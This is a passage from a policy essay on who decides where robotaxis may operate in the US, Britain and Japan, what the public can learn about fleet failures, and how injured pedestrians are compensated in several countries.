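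Meanwhile the agency has been removing rules written for human drivers. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) counts 14 final rules on June 3, 2026, that deleted text NHTSA considered obsolete. The agency has also proposed letting driverless cars omit the brake pedal, without changing braking performance requirements. Morrison sees no point in mirrors on a car that no human will ever drive, and he is probably right. But if a stalled car without controls blocks an ambulance, a firefighter can't drive it away, and Morrison has told companies that such obstruction is unacceptable.

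Until those changes take effect, a manufacturer whose car lacks required equipment can apply for a temporary exemption. One of the legal grounds for granting it requires the car to have an "overall safety level" at least equal to that of cars that comply. This is another test of total safety, so a gain for passengers could in principle offset a loss for people outside the car. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, received a two-year exemption in the summer of 2026. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercabs into service in Austin without going through the exemption process.

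A pedestrian can't sue a company simply for breaking a federal vehicle standard, though the breach may help her in an ordinary injury claim. She can petition NHTSA to open a defect investigation or write a new rule. The agency is supposed to answer within 120 days and may deny the petition.

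## Who decides, who is told and who pays

In the United States, state governments mostly decide which cities robotaxis serve, and a city council that objects may have no power to refuse. Residents can petition NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, but the process is slow and the agency doesn't choose the cities. Britain and Japan give local bodies a formal part in the decision. Countries also differ in what residents can find out about a fleet's failures, and in who compensates the people it injures.

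### How American law divides the power

The 1966 federal vehicle safety law stops states from enforcing their own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already covers, a restriction known as pre-emption. No federal standard yet covers how software drives, so states can decide whether driverless cars may use their roads and on what conditions.

States can in turn bar their cities from regulating driverless cars. Texas did so in 2017, so Austin could not restrict Waymo's service when the company's cars kept passing stopped school buses. California's vehicle code bars cities from making rules on anything it covers unless it expressly allows them to. A company there needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from the utilities commission to sell rides in them. Neither agency needs the city's consent to issue a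 permit.

In August 2023 the commission approved Cruise's and Waymo's services over San Francisco's objections. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had reported 55 occasions that year on which driverless cars got in her crews' way. City transport officials had asked the commission to let the services grow in stages and to collect better data on stalled cars, but the majority didn't require the stages. John Reynolds, who voted for approval and had been a lawyer at Cruise, said that the commission didn't yet have the data to judge the cars against human drivers, but that he believed in their potential. Genevieve Shiroma voted no because she wanted fuller answers about emergency crews. The city asked for a rehearing and then sued, but Waymo kept its permit.

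A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet. In October the department suspended Cruise's permit. Maheshwari and Nyholm test for domination by asking whether a company can act with impunity and whether it can act at will. Cruise could not act with impunity, but the second test is harder to apply. Both companies needed permits, but within them they chose their own routes, number of cars and pace, and the people on those routes had no way to slow them down.

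The two companies' later crash figures suggest that the city was right to worry about Cruise. The commission gave both companies the same permission on the same day. Expansion in stages would have let the safer fleet grow while holding the other back.

San Francisco had far more say at its airport, which it owns. In 2025 the airport gave Waymo a permit that allowed trips with a human at the wheel, then driverless trips for staff, and then trips for paying passengers. The city could set these stages as a landlord but couldn't get them for its streets. This would trouble Ripstein and Waldron, who think streets matter because no owner can set the terms there. If no owner may control the streets, elected bodies have to, but the residents' own council had less control over them than a landlord would.

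### Disputes in American cities since 2025

New York came closest to letting towns choose whether to allow driverless cars, a choice San Francisco didn't have. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes Governor Kathy Hochul's plan to let places like Buffalo and Albany opt in to driverless pilots, with a $1 million fee for each participating company. The plan left out New York City, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). Hochul withdrew it in February 2026, before legislators had formally considered it, after unions, safety campaigners and a drivers' guild backed by Uber objected. Waymo's permit to test in New York City has since expired, and no company may run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

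Boston's councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would keep driverless cars out until the city had studied their effects on drivers' jobs. After that, each car would still need a human safety operator on board. An advisory committee would recommend whether to admit the cars, and the magazine Reason noted that the ordinance reserved seats on it for four labour organisations. Claims Journal (2025) reported in October that the proposal wasn't ready for a vote, and the council doesn't appear to have held one since. At state level, Governor Maura Healey's office dropped a provision to legalise driverless taxis from an economic development bill after the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers, opposed it. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reports that the office did so in the spring, though it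 became public only at the end of November.

The Minneapolis council went further, passing an ordinance that would have required a licensed human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless taxi from October 2027. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and on October 15, 2026, the council failed to override the veto, as FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported. His office had called the ordinance "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Minnesota's legislature had failed to pass a statewide law in the spring, so it isn't clear whether the city had the power to act.

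These ordinances are mostly about drivers' jobs, which are a proper subject for a council but a different concern from pedestrians'. A monitor in the car would give people on the street someone to talk to when it blocks the kerb. But a monitor is unreliable protection against a crash, since Uber's test car had one when it killed Elaine Herzberg.

St Paul's council president proposed that the planning commission study the cars and then suggest rules on safety, data and workers, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026). Portland, Oregon, has had a city permit since 2018. According to OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026), a council committee there met in July 2026 and discussed capping the size of fleets, limiting where cars load, requiring data and charging by the mile. A mileage charge would discourage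 companies from sending empty cars round the block, which neither a crash standard nor a monitor does.

### Congress

The draft SELF DRIVE Act would settle most of these disputes in the companies' favour. A state or city could not regulate any automated vehicle whose maker had a safety case on file with NHTSA, though one lawyer suggests in Smart Cities Dive that rules for vehicles already in use might survive. Representative Debbie Dingell, who helped write the bill, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it in subcommittee in February 2026. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told the subcommittee that the draft would let companies put cars on the road without notifying the public and hide the details of crashes. If the group is right, the bill would come close to failing both tests of domination, because nobody near the cars could refuse them and the one agency that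 could discipline the company would learn less than it does now.

Rules for driverless trucks have had an easier time in Congress than rules for driverless cars. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill with national rules for driverless trucks, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. A different committee handles cars, and in June its members still hadn't agreed on a bill. Its leaders hoped to attach the car bill to the highway law, which Congress had to renew by September 30. But in July the senator responsible for much of that law was already planning an extension to December 11, according to Ogozalek (2026) in *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*. Congress doesn't appear to have passed rules for either cars or trucks by early December 2026.

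San Francisco objects to federal pre-emption but appears to want federal rules that protect its emergency services. City leaders supported a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### Britain and Japan

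*Automated driving regulations* (Sever and Contissa, 2024) compared the laws of several countries and found that many dealt mainly with testing and still required some human involvement. Britain and Japan have since gone further, and both give local bodies a role in their permit systems.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can apply to the government for a permit to carry passengers. If the service resembles a taxi or minicab, the body that licenses taxis in that area must consent. In London this is Transport for London, which answers to the mayor, and elsewhere in England it is usually the council. The minister must also consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service would substantially affect.

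This veto is real but narrow. It doesn't cover privately owned self-driving cars or driverless delivery vans, although either can hit a pedestrian just as hard. Licensing bodies also exist mainly to protect passengers, and they deal constantly with taxi drivers, who would lose business to the new service. A council could easily refuse permission to protect taxi drivers, or grant it because the cars are comfortable and well run, without ever asking people on foot.

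Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. A company applies to the prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian board that oversees the police. Before approving a service, the commission must hear the views of the mayor of every municipality on the route. It must also find that the service will improve convenience or welfare for local people. The town of Eiheiji, where small driverless carts run along an old railway line, received the first permit.

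| Place | Who admits a robotaxi service | What local government can do |
|---|---|---|
| California | Two state agencies | Object, petition or sue |
| Texas | State motor vehicle department | Complain to the state |
| New York | Nobody yet | Nothing, since the opt-in plan failed |
| Britain | National government | Refuse consent to taxi-like services |
| Japan | Prefectural safety commission | Give an opinion that the commission must hear |

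Japan's mayors can't refuse a service, so they have less power than a British council. But under Japanese law the company's case depends on what residents gain, and no American state asks its regulators to consider that so directly. This requirement is close to Hansson's condition that a risk should work to the advantage of those who bear it, though it counts local people as a group. A service could therefore meet it by helping elderly passengers while making the road worse for children.

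### The case against a city veto

Business groups mainly object to the prospect of rules that differ from place to place. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supports the federal bill partly because it would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The argument is strong for a truck crossing ten states, and for anything built into a car, since no company can make one braking system for Oakland and another for Berkeley. The San Francisco Bay Area has about a hundred cities and towns, and if any of them could close its roads to driverless cars, a taxi service for the region might be impossible.

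The argument against local rules is much weaker for rules about where and when the cars may go. Robotaxis already obey speed limits and school zones that change from one street to the next. To add a ban on empty cars near a playground, a company only has to change the map its software uses.

Delaying driverless cars can also lead to injuries. Suppose a city keeps out for a year a fleet that would have driven 20 million miles there. By Waymo's own benchmark, the fleet would have prevented about six crashes that injured a pedestrian. By the lower IIHS rate, adjusted for unreported crashes, it would have prevented about two. If nearly half the miles were empty and replaced no human driving, those figures would drop to about three and one. Most of the benefit would go to people in vehicles. By Waymo's benchmark, the fleet would have prevented about 60 injury crashes of all kinds, or about 26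 after the same correction for empty miles. A council that voted for the delay should have to defend allowing those injuries. But these estimates use Waymo's record. Keeping out Cruise's cars for a year would probably have prevented crashes, and in 2023 nobody could be sure whether a city was getting a fleet like Waymo's or one like Cruise's.

Residents don't speak for everyone who uses a street. I find this objection the hardest to answer, and city governments like it least.

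Commuters, visitors and delivery riders cross the streets too, and so do blind people, who are a small minority in any town and might gain the most from driverless cars. Council votes also attract whoever has the most at stake. Popa attributes Waymo's exclusion from New York City to the mayor, the unions and the taxi lobby. The company has responded by spending about $1.1 million on lobbying the state in the first half of 2026 and funding a new group that calls itself a "statewide coalition of New Yorkers", according to Jefferson.

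State governments have the same defects. Most of the voters who elect a governor will never cross the street in question, and lobbyists can influence one state capital more easily than a hundred town halls. Himmelreich's concern about legitimate authority is consistent with dividing the decisions between levels of government, so that the state or nation judges whether a car drives safely and the city decides how many may use a narrow street at school time. A city can also change its decision. San Francisco's voters warmed to robotaxis after 2023, so if the city had refused them that year, the refusal might not have lasted.

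### What the public can find out

The public can read the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, but a company may ask the agency to withhold its description of a crash as confidential business information. Tesla did this for nearly all its reports in the first months of its robotaxi service, so readers could see that a Tesla had hit something but not how. California's Department of Motor Vehicles posts collision reports online, and the utilities commission publishes much of what operators file with it, including mileage data showing how far Waymo's cars drive empty.

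Stalled cars are harder to track. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, but many also requested confirmation from remote staff. Moe and Andrews describe in *Make Room for Robots* how the requests overwhelmed the staff and the cars stopped in the road. One emergency dispatcher waited on hold for nearly an hour. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, with 64 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, but it took public hearings to get these figures.

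Moe and Andrews argue that cities can do a good deal without new powers. A city can write requirements for incident reports and remote staffing levels into any permit or contract it signs, name one official to receive complaints, and publish what it learns. Much of this depends on the city having the power to issue permits. Chicago controls its pavements, so one alderman was able to block delivery robots from spreading further in his area after residents complained. More than a quarter of the 4,300 people who signed a petition about the robots also reported incidents. Austin has no such control over robotaxis, but it collects complaints about them and publishes the results online. This can't stop a company from acting at will, but it makes it harder for the company to avoid consequences, because state and federal officials can see the same complaints.

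Britain's 2024 Act has provisions aimed at conduct like Cruise's. It will create inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, and who publish their findings. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable. The government plans to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

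### Citing a car with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They couldn't write a ticket because California's moving violations applied only to human drivers. Police could still issue parking tickets, which go to the vehicle's owner. Texas law already treated the owner of the driving software as the operator, so police there could cite the company.

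Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Under the same rules, companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and move their cars out of an area when officials order it cleared. The wait during the blackout would now break the 30-second limit.

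The notice carries no fine, so its force depends on whether the department uses it to restrict a company's permit, which would hurt the company far more than a ticket would. Notices could work better than fines, because 30 of them for the same mistake point to one fault in the software and give officials a reason to demand a repair. They could also work worse, if the department files them and does nothing. California has given police a way to begin holding a company to account, but the company's impunity will end only if officials act on the notices.

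### One injured pedestrian in four countries

Suppose a robotaxi hits a woman called Elena as she crosses in the middle of a block at dusk, and her broken hip keeps her off work for months. In most American states she has two main ways to claim. She can sue for negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by letting its cars pass parked vans too fast. Or she can sue under product liability and show that the software or the car was defective. California has let bystanders as well as buyers bring product liability claims since 1969.

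Negligence is simpler to explain to a jury than a product defect. When a Cruise test car knocked down a motorcyclist in San Francisco in December 2017, he sued General Motors as if the car were a careless driver. The company accepted that the car had to use reasonable care, and the two sides settled. Proving a defect usually takes expert witnesses and the car's own records, which the company holds, so an injured pedestrian may spend more on proving what happened than her claim is worth.

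Elena has some advantages over a person hit by a human driver. California requires a driverless operator to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, while an ordinary driver needs only $30,000 of insurance for injuries to one person. The car's cameras probably recorded everything. Passengers often accept company terms that require private arbitration, but Elena accepted no terms, so she can go to court. The woman the Cruise car dragged reportedly settled for at least $8 million. But settlements are usually confidential, so the next person hit learns little from them.

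Some critics think this system protects lawyers more than pedestrians. In the opinion article *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the injury-claims industry the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Lawyers who live on crash claims could lose income if there were fewer crashes. But a company that wanted to avoid those lawyers could support a rule that compensates injured people regardless of who was at fault, roughly as some other countries do.

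Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay first when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. An injured pedestrian does not need to prove a defect or work out which company made the mistake. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The pedestrian must still show that the car "caused" the accident, and lawyers disagree about whether a car that did everything right has caused a collision with someone who ran out in front of it. The insurer can also reduce the payment if the pedestrian was careless.

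Germany has held a car's keeper liable even without fault since 1909. The keeper, in this case the operator, owes Elena compensation because its vehicle injured her while in use. It avoids liability only if the cause was force majeure, such as a natural disaster, and a pedestrian stepping out doesn't count. German law caps the total compensation for one accident at €10 million for cars driven by software, twice the usual limit. Children under ten generally bear no share of the blame for a collision with a car.

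Dutch law protects pedestrians and cyclists most strongly. The owner of a motor vehicle must compensate them unless the accident was beyond the owner's control, and a fault in the vehicle does not count as beyond the owner's control. Under rules that the Dutch Supreme Court developed in the 1990s, victims under 14 receive full compensation and older victims at least half, unless they acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent.

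| | What Elena must show | Her share if a court finds her 60% to blame | If she were eight years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Negligence or a defect | Nothing | Depends on the care expected at her age |
| California | Negligence or a defect | 40% | Depends on the care expected at her age |
| Britain | That the car caused the accident | 40% | Usually all or nearly all |
| Germany | That the car injured her while in use | About 40%, or nothing if she was grossly careless | All |
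| Netherlands | That the car hit her | At least 50% | All |

The German and Dutch rules come close to what Fletcher proposed for one-sided risks, and they reverse the rules on blame that American motor clubs won in the 1920s. From December 9, 2026, a new European Union directive will also make claims against manufacturers easier. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence. Elena would hardly need the directive in Germany or the Netherlands, where she can already claim from the vehicle's insurer, but it should help the insurer recover the cost from whoever wrote the software.

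Strict liability only makes the operator pay for injuries. The operator can still change its cars' behaviour overnight without asking anyone. None of these systems does much for a wheelchair user when a stalled robotaxi blocks her way home for an hour. Because she has no injury, she would struggle to find anything to claim for in any of the four countries.
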